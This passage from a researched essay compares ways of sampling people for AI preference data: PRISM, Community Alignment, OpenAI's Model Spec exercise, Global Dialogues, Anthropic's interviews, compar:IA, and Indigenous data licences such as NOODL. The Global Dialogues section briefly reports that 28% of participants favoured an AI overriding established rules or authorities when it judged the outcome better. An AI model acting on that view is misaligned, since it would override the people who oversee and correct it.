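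Some of the spread among people must be chance. A person who saw 20 requests saw about 14 on these two scales, or about seven on each if they divided evenly. With so few, someone who picked at random among the three prepared responses would often score 0.35 or 0.65 and appear to have leanings. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, so it gives less information about people who were content with what chatbots already write. The 41% figure applies to English. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. None of this explains why the models' English responses were so consistently to one side of people who were, on average, in the middle.

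Developers usually produce the responses that people compare by generating several at random from a model, using a setting called temperature to vary the wording. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If all the responses are secular, a religious participant picks the warmest, and the dataset records a preference for warmth. Recruiting more religious participants to compare such responses adds more records of the same kind, but doesn't show that they wanted a religious reply.

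On average across the models, an ordinary set of four responses included a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival response 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because it changes the wording more than the values expressed. If 1,000 people each judge one set, only about 150 of them can show a preference for a traditional response.

Zhang and colleagues address this with a simple method they call negatively correlated sampling. Instead of drawing four separate responses, they told one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model writes them together, so a secular first answer makes a secular second one less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%. With this method, 600 of the 1,000 people can express a preference for tradition, whereas the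 developer would need 4,000 people to get that many under the old method.

To see whether this changes what a model learns, Zhang and colleagues took the opening requests from PRISM and prepared three versions of the dataset:

- four ordinary responses from a single Llama model
- PRISM's original responses, from 21 different models
- four deliberately different responses from the single Llama model

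GPT-4o then stood in for the participants and always chose the response closest to one value, such as tradition, simulating a crowd that agreed almost perfectly and never got tired. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices using several standard methods, and GPT-4o compared the results with the original models. When trained on choices between ordinary responses, even from 21 models, the fine-tuned versions won only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. When trained on choices between the deliberately different responses, they won about 70 to 90% of the time.

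I find this the most important result for anyone planning a global sample.

When the responses on offer were too similar, the models learned almost nothing even from a crowd in near-perfect agreement, so spending more on recruitment alone would have been wasted. However, real people are less consistent than a judge model, so the gain from human choices is probably smaller. A model also wrote the varied responses, so they differ only in ways that a model produced. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested sometimes caricatured national opinion, and a participant in India may likewise be choosing between caricatures.

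### The Community Alignment dataset

The preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues released came from 3,603 paid annotators, hired through a data-labelling platform. They were a separate group from the 15,000 people in the YouGov survey, but lived in the same five countries. They made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in a language other than English. For the first message of each conversation, three of the four responses were deliberately different and the fourth was an ordinary Llama answer.

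The median annotator made 67 comparisons, while the median PRISM participant made 19. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how people disagreed about the same four responses. This is rarely possible with PRISM, because its participants mostly wrote their own requests.

The 3,603 annotators represent the public less well than the 15,000 people surveyed. Zhang and colleagues balanced a subset of 2,215 annotators by age, gender and ethnicity, but they avoid calling it representative because they did not match it on education or region. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and went through training and attention checks. These paid, trained workers may differ from other people in their countries in ways that age and gender don't capture. A model trained on the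 dataset learns from the annotators' judgments, not from the survey results.

The Community Alignment dataset weakens the argument that no feasible annotation effort could match national surveys. When Agarwal and colleagues kept only the conversations that annotators had started themselves, they still had 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil. Their own survey-based dataset had about 18,000 for each. Paid annotation can supply enough data for a country if somebody funds it, but so far it has been funded for five countries, none of them low-income or in Africa.

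### OpenAI's exercise

OpenAI used a similar method to check its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the results of a fuller exercise that August.

About 1,000 people took part, living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the US, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, the UK, India, Kenya and Japan. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 requests that OpenAI had written. One response came from GPT-4o, and the other three reflected different opinions about the best answer, which is close to the remedy Zhang and colleagues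 propose.

OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec, but had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to it and compared its rankings with theirs. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

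That 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other. OpenAI also warns that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may have been there from the start. A different model applying the same rules might produce a different figure.

OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposals, partly with an automated process and partly by having a researcher read the responses. Its staff decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, gives the wording of one adopted change. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. The new rule allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, and clarifies that it applies to any politician, party or topic.

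OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed to do more research and product work first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced such a feature that October. By March 2026 the company was retreating from it in favour of business products, after technical problems in testing, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026).

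OpenAI has a reasonable defence for overruling people. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and liking one tailored campaign message doesn't mean approving of millions of them. But a company could use the same defence to accept the public's view when it is convenient and call it uninformed when it isn't. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) observes that the provider keeps final authority. OpenAI also never asked the participants whether its proposed rules reflected what they meant.

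### The January 2026 follow-up

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) returned to the same data to find out why people preferred some responses over others. Participants in the original exercise had also rated criteria for a good response, from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"), and could write their own. The OpenAI researchers cleaned up about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests and reduced them to about four per request.

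A new study then covered 140 of the requests, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. When two responses scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This held for both the newcomers and the people who had written the criteria. Agreement with the averaged ranking of all participants was higher, at about 75%, as one would expect, since averaging hides the people who disagree.

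In one of the requests, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four final criteria is that the response should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A sample drawn mostly from countries where the majority disapproves of homosexuality would very likely have produced a different criterion. About 17 people judged each request, and if they were typical of the pool, five or six lived in the US. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists of criteria often reflect the dominant views in their pool, and that opt-in recruitment shaped who was in it.

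The follow-up added new participants only for testing, so it did not widen the group whose opinions are reflected in the criteria. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

### The samples side by side

| | Countries | Languages | Recruitment | Matched on | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (1,500 people) | Born in 75; UK, US and 33 smaller country studies | English | Prolific | Age, gender and ethnicity in the UK and US; gender elsewhere where possible | £9 an hour |
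| Community Alignment survey (15,000) | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | YouGov | Age, gender, education, region; race in the US | Not stated |
| Community Alignment dataset (3,603) | The same five | The same five | Data-labelling platform | Age, gender and ethnicity, for a subset of 2,215 | $28 to $90 an hour |
| OpenAI's exercise (about 1,000) | Living in 19, from more than 50 | English to read; any language to explain choices | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

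No project in the table combines many countries with many languages. PRISM and OpenAI reached more countries by accepting only people who know English, who are a small and unusual part of the population in Chile or Japan. Zhang and colleagues worked in local languages but could cover only five countries. All of them missed people who are offline, and how badly that distorts the answers in poorer countries needs to be measured.

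Other projects have saved money in other ways. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects French speakers' requests and their choices between models. It may in future ask volunteers for broad details about themselves. Without these, nobody can weight the votes to match the French population, however many votes there are. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark, hired bilingual local raters, three for each response. Its 12 raters for India were four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. They used their local knowledge to apply written standards on safety and cultural appropriateness. Small expert panels make sense for that task, but not for finding out what the public prefers.

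### What a preferred response tells a developer

Critics can object that people's choices between responses are shaped by things that have little to do with values. In PRISM, participants gave higher scores to longer answers and lower scores to refusals and to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so they don't make the ratings worthless. But a developer who sees one country prefer model A should check whether A merely refuses less often.

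People may also prefer responses that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want an AI to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. National surveys have the same problem, but it matters more here because the AI is trained directly on these preferences.

Supporters can answer that these are problems with how developers use the data. A developer can control for response length, collect explanations along with choices, and refuse to train on preferences it thinks harmful, and it would still learn more about what people want from a chatbot than it could from any survey about religion or work. That answer seems right to me, though incomplete.

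The sampling has a problem that is harder to fix. PRISM's regional quotas are similar in size for regions with very different populations. A third of OpenAI's participants lived in the US, which has about 4% of the world's people. The Community Alignment dataset covers five countries that Zhang and colleagues chose. It is hard to say what population any of these full samples represents, whether humanity or the users of a particular system, so an average over one of them describes its participants and no other clear group.

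## The case for one sample of humanity, and the case for sampling users

National surveys and online preference studies both start by choosing countries. Some people instead propose sampling from a single pool, regardless of nationality, but they disagree about whose opinions the sample should represent. Some say the pool should be everyone an AI system affects, which for a widely used system is close to all of humanity. Others say it should be the system's users.

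### Why everyone affected should count equally

A company in California decides how its assistant answers a schoolgirl in Lagos who asks about contraception, and whether it helps a landlord in Dhaka write an eviction letter. None of these people can vote in California, and the landlord's tenant may never have heard of the assistant. Many democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. If they are right, the tenant should have a say because the letter affects her, whatever her nationality. A simple average of national results makes people's influence depend on their nationality, since it gives one person in Malta as much influence as more than 2,000 people in India.

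The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, adds a practical reason in *Global Dialogues*, which warns that decisions about AI fall by default to a small share of the people they are likely to affect, leading to blind spots and overlooked failures. A developer can accept this without accepting the democratic argument, because its staff can't easily foresee how a model will fail in places none of them know.

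Counting everyone equally is a simplification, though. An applicant whose CV a chatbot ranks has more at stake than someone who occasionally reads an AI-written web page. Evan Hadfield, a CIP researcher, defends "one person, one unit" as a reasonable default, but he accepts that a survey on AI governance might weight countries by their AI capability or their influence on regulation. Since nobody has measured how much AI affects each person, equal weights are probably the easiest to defend.

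### Global Dialogues

CIP tries to put this view into practice through Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions about AI with roughly 1,000 people in each round. CIP launched it publicly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The recruitment site Prolific, which PRISM's creators also used, finds the participants and supplies their demographic details. Prolific sets quotas meant to mirror the world's population and opens the study in more than 70 countries at once. If too few people in one group take part, its staff republish the study for that group and redistribute the remaining places. CIP has the questions translated into seven languages, partly by machine and partly by people who adapt them to the region.

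Participants then spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform for large group discussions, where they type answers to open questions and vote on each other's answers. Software translates between languages. The method grew out of *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023), which combined such discussions with "bridging-based ranking", a method that favours answers supported by people in different groups. Suppose 90% of young participants and 30% of older ones agree with one answer, while 60% of each group agree with another. If the sample is mostly young, a simple count ranks the first answer higher, but a bridging method ranks the second higher.

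Bridging makes the composition of the sample matter less, because a group's support counts even if the group is small. But it doesn't help people who are missing from the sample. If no one from rural Bihar takes part, an answer that most people there would reject can still count as consensus.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. The project lists Meta, the Canadian AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among the organisations that used its findings to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. Using the findings this way influences what organisations measure, but it is much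 less direct than training a model on people's choices.

CIP says it engaged over 10,000 people in six dialogues during 2025. Hadfield counts about 7,500 participants in the first seven rounds, so six of those rounds can't account for 10,000. The larger figure may include other exercises, such as one in which about 1,000 Americans discussed political bias in AI.

### What "representative" means there

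When a reader asked about its methods, the Collective Intelligence Project described one round as a "stratified representative sample". *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) calls the recruitment purposive, meaning that the organisers decide what kinds of people they need and look for them. The participants were a quota sample from an opt-in online panel and were not drawn at random, so "representative" describes the sample's make-up.

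Hadfield's index measures how closely a sample's make-up matches the world's. It equals 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population. If 60% of the population live in one country and 40% in another, but the sample splits 90 to 10, each difference is 30 percentage points and the score is 1 − ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7. Matching the population would mean replacing 30% of the participants with people from the second country.

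Averaged over seven rounds, Global Dialogues scored as follows:

| Groups compared | Score | Share of the sample in the wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.99 | 1% |
| Continent | 0.83 | 17% |
| Religion | 0.81 | 19% |
| Country | 0.60 | 40% |
| Country, and town or countryside | 0.42 | 58% |
| Country, sex and age together | 0.34 | 66% |

The last score is low partly because the population table has 2,699 combinations of country, sex and age, too many for a sample of 1,000 to fill. Even an ideally chosen sample of that size would score about 0.79. Sample size doesn't explain the score for town and countryside, because an ideal sample would reach 0.95. The scores hardly changed from the first round to the seventh.

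Hadfield attributes the shortfall to geographic concentration and too few rural people in online surveys, but scores the regions together and doesn't name the weak ones. Parts of Africa and Asia are the most likely to fall short. PRISM had to cap its European and North American participants on the same recruitment site, and a sample of 1,000 proportional to world population would need about 180 people from India and 180 from China.

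Weighting can correct some of this, but it makes the estimates much less precise. The average round had 1,075 participants. When Hadfield weights them to match the world by country, sex and age, the effective sample size falls to 189, which means a margin of error of about 7 points. Weighting by country and urban or rural residence reduces it to about 96, with a margin of 10 points. These figures may be too pessimistic. By Hadfield's formula, unequal weights alone would reduce the 1,075 to about 350. The rest of the drop to 189 comes from participants who match no group in the population table, who seem to be nearly half of the total. The paper doesn't explain why so many don't match.

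Hadfield ran the same calculation on the World Values Survey. Its effective sample size was far larger, at about 5,700 per wave, but it scored only 0.20 for country, sex and age, because the average wave covered about 40 countries. Global Dialogues covers more of the world than the World Values Survey, but less precisely. On composition alone, CIP has some support for its claim that Global Dialogues is the world's most representative signal of what people want from AI.

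As Hadfield points out, a sample can match a population's demographics and still differ from it in other ways. Everyone on Prolific is online, so even participants who fit the demographic targets may differ from their neighbours. CIP reports that 47% of participants said their conversations with chatbots made them more certain of their beliefs. If that is a share of all participants, at least 47% of them use chatbots, while Gallup found that only 43% of adults in its median country had ever tried AI of any kind. The project was designed to hear from humanity, but it seems to hear mostly from people who are online, many of whom already use AI.

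### Drawing places before people

The Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, which met online in 2021, tried to avoid this problem by starting from a map. It was a citizens' assembly, meaning that a group of ordinary people chosen largely by lottery studied a question together and made recommendations. According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organisers chose its members in four steps:

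1. A computer drew 100 points on the globe, using NASA data on population density, so that crowded areas had a higher chance. The organisers capped the result so that large countries wouldn't get too many points.
2. Near each point, the organisers found a local organisation to act as host, such as a library, sports club or faith group.
3. Each host looked for four to six willing people, mostly by knocking on doors and talking to people in the street. That produced a pool of 675.
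4. A second lottery picked one person per point, so that the 100 matched the world by sex, age, education, geography and attitude to climate change.

The organisers recruited people at their doors and on the street because these methods work everywhere and don't favour people who own a phone or have a formal address. They didn't use population registers. Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, explains that censuses are more likely to miss refugees, nomads, migrants and homeless people.

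The assembly's members closely matched its targets, according to *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023). This evaluation was not independent, since Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees and a co-author had been a notetaker in the assembly. People who had never been to school or had left before the age of 12 made up 32% of the members, against a target of 32.5%. Women made up 50%, against 49.6%, and people who didn't see climate change as a global crisis made up 32%, against 33.1%. An online panel that recruits English speakers is unlikely to include nearly as many people with so little schooling.

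The map also shows how many countries a sample of 100 people leaves out. The points fell in only 49 countries and territories, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States. Japan and Mexico had none, though each has about 1.6% of the world's people. If the points were drawn independently, a country of that size would be missed about one time in five. No point fell in Haiti or on a Pacific island, although climate change seriously threatens both. The organisers hoped to draw 1,000 points in a future assembly, which would almost never miss a country as populous as Japan.

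The third step was the weakest. Hosts could recruit anywhere within 200 kilometres of the point, a circle about the size of Greece. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and member, but Curato and colleagues found hosts who had recruited friends, people from their language courses or colleagues from other organisations. Many had little choice, because Covid lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in some places and approaching strangers about a political event is risky under an authoritarian government. One Latin American host thought recruiting in the street was unsafe.

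The Global Assembly drew places at random, but in many of them the host then recruited whoever they could find, so nobody can calculate a given person's chance of selection. People with friends in civil society organisations probably had a better chance than their neighbours. Curato and colleagues suggest that in close-knit communities a host will know almost everyone anyway. That is fair to the hosts, but it doesn't help anyone estimate what the neighbours think.

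Although the process started offline, members spent 68 hours in online sessions over about 12 weeks. Hosts supplied the connection, and translators helped those who didn't speak English. Curato and colleagues report that power cuts, poor connections and dependence on English translators still held some members back. Ninety-eight people took part, according to the Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*. Even if they had been chosen perfectly at random, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would have been about 10 points. The organisers wanted considered recommendations from a varied group, and 98 people are enough for that.

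Some campaigners want to repeat the method for AI. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) proposes a global assembly chosen by lottery, alongside assemblies that communities organise themselves, as one of five ways to involve the public in AI governance. A developer could also use only the first step, drawing places at random in proportion to population and sending trained interviewers there to collect a few thousand comparisons between AI responses.

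### Why users should come first

Supporters of sampling users can argue that a developer owes most to the people who rely on its product. Users also know what they are judging. PRISM found that people's abstract statements about good AI behaviour only weakly matched their later choices, and someone who has used an assistant for a year has made thousands of such choices.

A developer also has a list of its users, a sampling frame that no pollster has. If the target population is everyone with an account, the list covers almost all of it, including people in villages that survey teams can't reach. The developer could draw 2,000 accounts at random in each language, invite their holders, remind those who don't answer and publish the response rate. This would produce a probability sample of users for a tiny fraction of the cost of a national survey.

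Anthropic has come closest to using this advantage. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed during one week in December 2025. 80,508 people took part, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. None of the preference studies that recruited online came near that combination of countries and languages.

Anthropic could afford the interviews because Claude conducted them. According to Anthropic, researchers set the goals and revised an interview guide that Claude drafted. Claude then interviewed each participant in their own language, adapting its follow-up questions to their answers, and afterwards sorted the answers into categories. Asked what they would want from AI if they could wave a magic wand, 19% of people described more meaningful work, 14% personal growth or better health, and 11% more free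 time. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%).

Follow-up questions revealed things a multiple-choice survey would probably have missed. Many people first mentioned productivity, but when Claude asked what they hoped it would bring, they talked about time with their children or parents. In East Asia, people who wanted financial independence often linked it to their duty to their families. Knowing this is useful to a developer deciding how an assistant should respond to a woman whose father wants her to turn down a job abroad. But Anthropic says only that the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and doesn't describe training on them.

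Everyone was invited, but the participants were self-selected. Anthropic acknowledges that they were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that asking about hopes before worries may have skewed the answers. Some participants may also have held back criticism because an Anthropic model was asking the questions. In its April follow-up about work, Anthropic says it also had Claude infer people's occupations from remarks in the interviews.

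The participants were distributed very differently from the world's population. About 23,000 lived in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half the total. About 5,000 lived in South Asia, which has about a quarter of the world's people, and 2,000 lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15%.

This imbalance has only a small effect, at least on overall attitudes. Claude rated 33% of interviews as not positive about AI, with regional figures ranging from 24% in Sub-Saharan Africa to 36% in Western Europe. Weighting each region roughly by population would lower the overall figure by two or three percentage points.

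The difference between users and non-users can be much bigger. In late 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 members of the US public for Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) found that 70% of people who don't use AI were worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use it every day at work. For the worry that people will come to depend on AI for their thinking, the figures were 62% and 46%. Both gaps are 16 points, though these questions differ from the one about overall attitudes and the survey covered only one rich country.

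Users were a much better guide to the public's views on regulation. About 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and in private. They were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds said they adopt new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public, and the two groups had almost the same preferences across eight areas of policy. Users trusted AI companies more, though, and were less likely to want development slowed. Surveying only users would therefore have given the company a roughly accurate picture of public views on regulation, but too positive a picture of public views on the company itself.

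### Sampling whoever turns up

The French government samples users differently, through its compar:IA website, open since October 2024. Anyone can type a question, see two anonymous models' answers side by side and vote for one. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. By February 2026 it had gathered over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, about 89% of them in French, according to *compar:IA*.

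The site's target population is best described as a language community. That suits its purpose, since French made up only 1.5% of one widely used public collection of chatbot conversations. Visitors ask about what they need or are curious about, whereas OpenAI wrote the requests for its own exercise. The site is easy to use because it has no accounts, and cheap to run because it pays nobody.

However, nobody knows who the voters are. A vote in French may come from Lyon, Dakar or Montreal. *compar:IA* acknowledges that visitors tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, that many arrive through schools and universities, and that some are probably testing the models instead of using them. Science, technology and education account for about a third of the prompts. In 2026 the organisers expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site through a national digital skills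 programme, which would probably make its users even younger. People also hold back confidential matters because the government publishes the conversations, so few conversations involve legal or medical work.

### Users or everyone affected

Advocates of a world sample object that users are the people for whom the system already works. Anthropic found in 2025 that AI adoption was concentrated in a small number of regions, as with earlier technologies. Some people don't use AI because they are poor, and others because models write their language badly.

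Surveying only current users can perpetuate an assistant's weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant in English and 1,000 try it in Hausa, which it handles poorly. It gives good answers to 800 of the English speakers and 200 of the Hausa speakers, and the other 1,000 people give up. The developer then surveys the remaining users and learns that they are happy and that 80% of them speak English. If it improves the assistant for those users, the Hausa version stays poor, and the next survey looks just as good because it also leaves out the people who gave up.

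The developer could, and probably should, survey people who opened an account and then stopped using it. But it has no list of people who never opened an account, or of people who never use the system but are affected by it, like the tenant in Dhaka.

Advocates of user sampling reply that a sample of humanity would include many people who have never used an AI assistant. These people's answers about whether an assistant should remember past conversations, or how cautious it should be about medical advice, may be guesses that a developer then treats as values. CIP tries to reduce this problem by having participants discuss scenarios and trade-offs before they judge, though its participants are not the people with the least experience of AI. Whether non-users can give informed answers after a short introduction is an empirical question.

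Which group to sample seems to depend mainly on who bears the consequences of a decision. How long an assistant's answers should be, or whether it should speak of God to a religious user in mourning, mostly concerns the person reading the answers, so there is little reason to ask people who will never see them. Many participants in OpenAI's exercise wanted ChatGPT to write tailored political messages, but those messages go to voters who may never have used it. Ranking job applicants, writing eviction letters and giving one relative advice about another can also affect people who don't use the assistant. A sample of users who benefit from these tasks would leave out many of the people harmed by them.

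Many requests fall between the two. The diagnosis question from the invented country affects the doctor who types it, the patient and the family, but only the doctor need be a user. A developer could put such questions to both groups and see where they disagree. Anthropic's American survey already allows this comparison for fears about jobs, and Anthropic plans to extend the survey to other countries. But it drew the first round from YouGov's online panel, and in a low-income country an online panel would miss most of the non-users the survey is meant to reach.

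## The case for data collected and governed by communities

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to judge AI responses and then turned down two of their most popular proposals. It could do so because it had written the requests, chosen the participants and kept the data. Supporters of community governance object to this arrangement however good the sample is, because they think it gives the sampled community no part in decisions. Its members can't add a question, and they can't withdraw their answers if they dislike what the company does with them. Supporters want the communities that language and value data come from to collect the data, own them and set the terms for their use by others, a principle known as data sovereignty.

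The case is strongest where outsiders have already used data against a people. Early colonial censuses in New Zealand counted Māori tribes to track how well assimilation was working, as Tahu Kukutai, a co-founder of the Māori data sovereignty network, explains in MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). Schools punished children for speaking the Māori language, and the share of Māori who spoke it fell from 90% to 12%. In Te Ao Māori News' *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (2026), Māori technologist Amber Craig compares what AI companies do now with the surveying and taking of Māori land, and says she expects them to sell Māori knowledge back to Māori.

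A practical argument is also that official counts can miss many Indigenous people. Kukutai (2024) reports in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the 2018 census missed 16% of New Zealand's population and nearly a third of Māori. The statistics office filled the gaps from other government records. Without that correction, surveys weighted to the census would have given Māori too little influence.

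### The CARE principles

Indigenous researchers and their allies met in Botswana in 2018 to draft common rules for data about Indigenous peoples, who number more than 370 million in over 90 countries. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, set out the result. They define Indigenous data broadly, to include language, health records, family histories and information about land. The four principles are:

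- *Collective benefit*: the people the data come from should gain from them, for example through better services or tools of their own.
- *Authority to control*: Indigenous nations and communities decide the rules for the data, including data that a government or university holds.
- *Responsibility*: anyone who works with the data has to build a respectful relationship with the people and help them gain the skills to use the data themselves.
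- *Ethics*: the people themselves weigh the benefits, harms and possible future uses, by their own values.

Carroll and colleagues meant CARE to complement FAIR, an older set of principles under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR deals with the condition of the data, and CARE with the people and the purpose. Suppose a university has recorded fifty elders describing funeral customs. It can comply with FAIR without speaking to the elders again, by giving each recording a permanent identifier, a description, a common format and a clear licence. To comply with CARE, it also has to let the elders' community decide who may hear the recordings, and the community might refuse a company that wants to train a chatbot on them.

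Open-data norms conflict with CARE more directly. Research data used to belong to the researcher, and many funders now require researchers to release them to everyone. Neither arrangement gives the community a special say. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, adds that identical terms have unequal effects. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company may both download an open dataset of an African language, but the company has the computers, staff and money to turn it into a product first, which may leave local developers without a market.

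### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in the far north of New Zealand, is probably the best-known example of a community collecting its own data. Five iwi (tribes) own it collectively (RNZ, 2024). Over two decades the station had built up an archive of recordings in te reo Māori, including some of elders who grew up speaking the language. The local tribes gave its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, permission to digitise the archive. He and his partner Keoni Mahelona didn't want to give Facebook or YouTube rights over the recordings, so Te Hiku built its own platform.

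Transcribing the archive by hand was slow and expensive, so the station set out to teach a computer to do it, with money from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. This required hundreds of hours of speech matched to written text. Te Hiku first asked elders to come to the station and read phrases aloud. It wanted their support as well as their voices, but it also needed the voices of children, middle-aged people and second-language learners, as Mahelona says in NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

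Te Hiku therefore held a competition. Its staff contacted every Māori group they could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered a $5,000 grand prize to the group that submitted the most recordings. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, about 310 hours of speech. Most seem to have been unpaid. One contributor said that people trusted Te Hiku because it promised to act as guardian of the recordings and told them "you still own your audio" (MIT Technology Review, reprinted in part in helentodd, 2022, *Chicken-and-egg problem*).

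The station holds the recordings under a licence it wrote and named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship, and may use them only for the benefit of Māori. Outside developers can apply to use the software built on the recordings, but they must sign a legally binding agreement. According to Kukutai, the agreement bars them from using the software for surveillance or tracking, for mining Māori data, or for building their own collections of Māori text and speech.

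Te Hiku's speech recogniser works well, with 92% accuracy in te reo and 82% when speakers mix it with English, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a reprint of an IEEE Spectrum article. But Te Hiku needed more than a competition and a licence. It had raised $15 million by 2022, according to Mahelona's *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022). Few language communities could raise that much.

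### One speaker and three tribes

A community needs much less to build a narrower tool, as a project at the University of Waikato shows. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from 7 hours and 45 minutes of usable speech, all recorded by one woman, the translator and teacher Ngaringi Katipa. They paid her with a grant from Google, which set no conditions and claimed no ownership. In a listening test, 68 fluent speakers told her real voice from the synthetic one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

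Under ordinary intellectual property law, the voice belongs to Katipa. But Keegan says that in Māori thinking it belongs to the collective, because her ancestors handed the language down and her role is to protect it for her grandchildren. He hasn't released the model publicly and is discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three iwi. Anyone collecting opinions would face the same question of ownership. A participant may feel free to tell a company how an assistant should discuss her family's history, while her relatives feel that the answer isn't hers alone to give.

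### Masakhane and an African licence

Masakhane, a collaboration of researchers working on African languages, has produced datasets that other developers use widely. Companies have trained commercial models on them, but African researchers can access those models only through paid interfaces. Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, tested how best to prompt such models for usable text in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. Researchers were trying to buy back some of the data that speakers of those languages had supplied.

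Chijioke Okorie, Melissa Omino and their colleagues designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) to prevent this. Users in Africa, and in any other country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income, can download the data on terms much like those of an ordinary open licence. They must credit the source and share any dataset they derive from it on the same terms. Before they start, users in high-income countries must also contact the dataset's owner and provide a benefit the owner names, such as money, computing power, training or a part in building the system.

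DhoNam, the first dataset released under the NOODL licence, contains speech in Dholuo, which about 5 million Kenyans speak. Lilian Wanzare and her team at Maseno University held workshops with the people who helped create it, and those people chose the licence. Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* lists each speaker's gender, age group and county, so developers can check whether the recordings overrepresent young people or one county.

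In a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski is sympathetic to the licence but finds several weaknesses. The licence doesn't define a fair benefit, and it is unclear what a community could do if a company ignored its terms. Chinese companies are exempt from the benefit rule because China wasn't classed as a high-income country in April 2026. Lelapa.ai, a research lab, has written a variant called Esethu that divides the world into two groups, Africa and everywhere else.

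Tarkowski counted only one dataset under NOODL, but there are at least two more. One of these contains over 350 clips from Ugandan radio, which Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) offers for research and non-commercial use. NOODL has no general ban on commercial use, so a company that wanted to follow the rules would have to ask which terms apply.

### Common Voice changes its terms

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has collected speech from volunteers since 2017 through its Common Voice website. The collection now has more than 30,000 hours in about 300 languages. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Redefines How AI Data Is Created* (2025) gives the number of contributors as over a million in one place and 750,000 in another.

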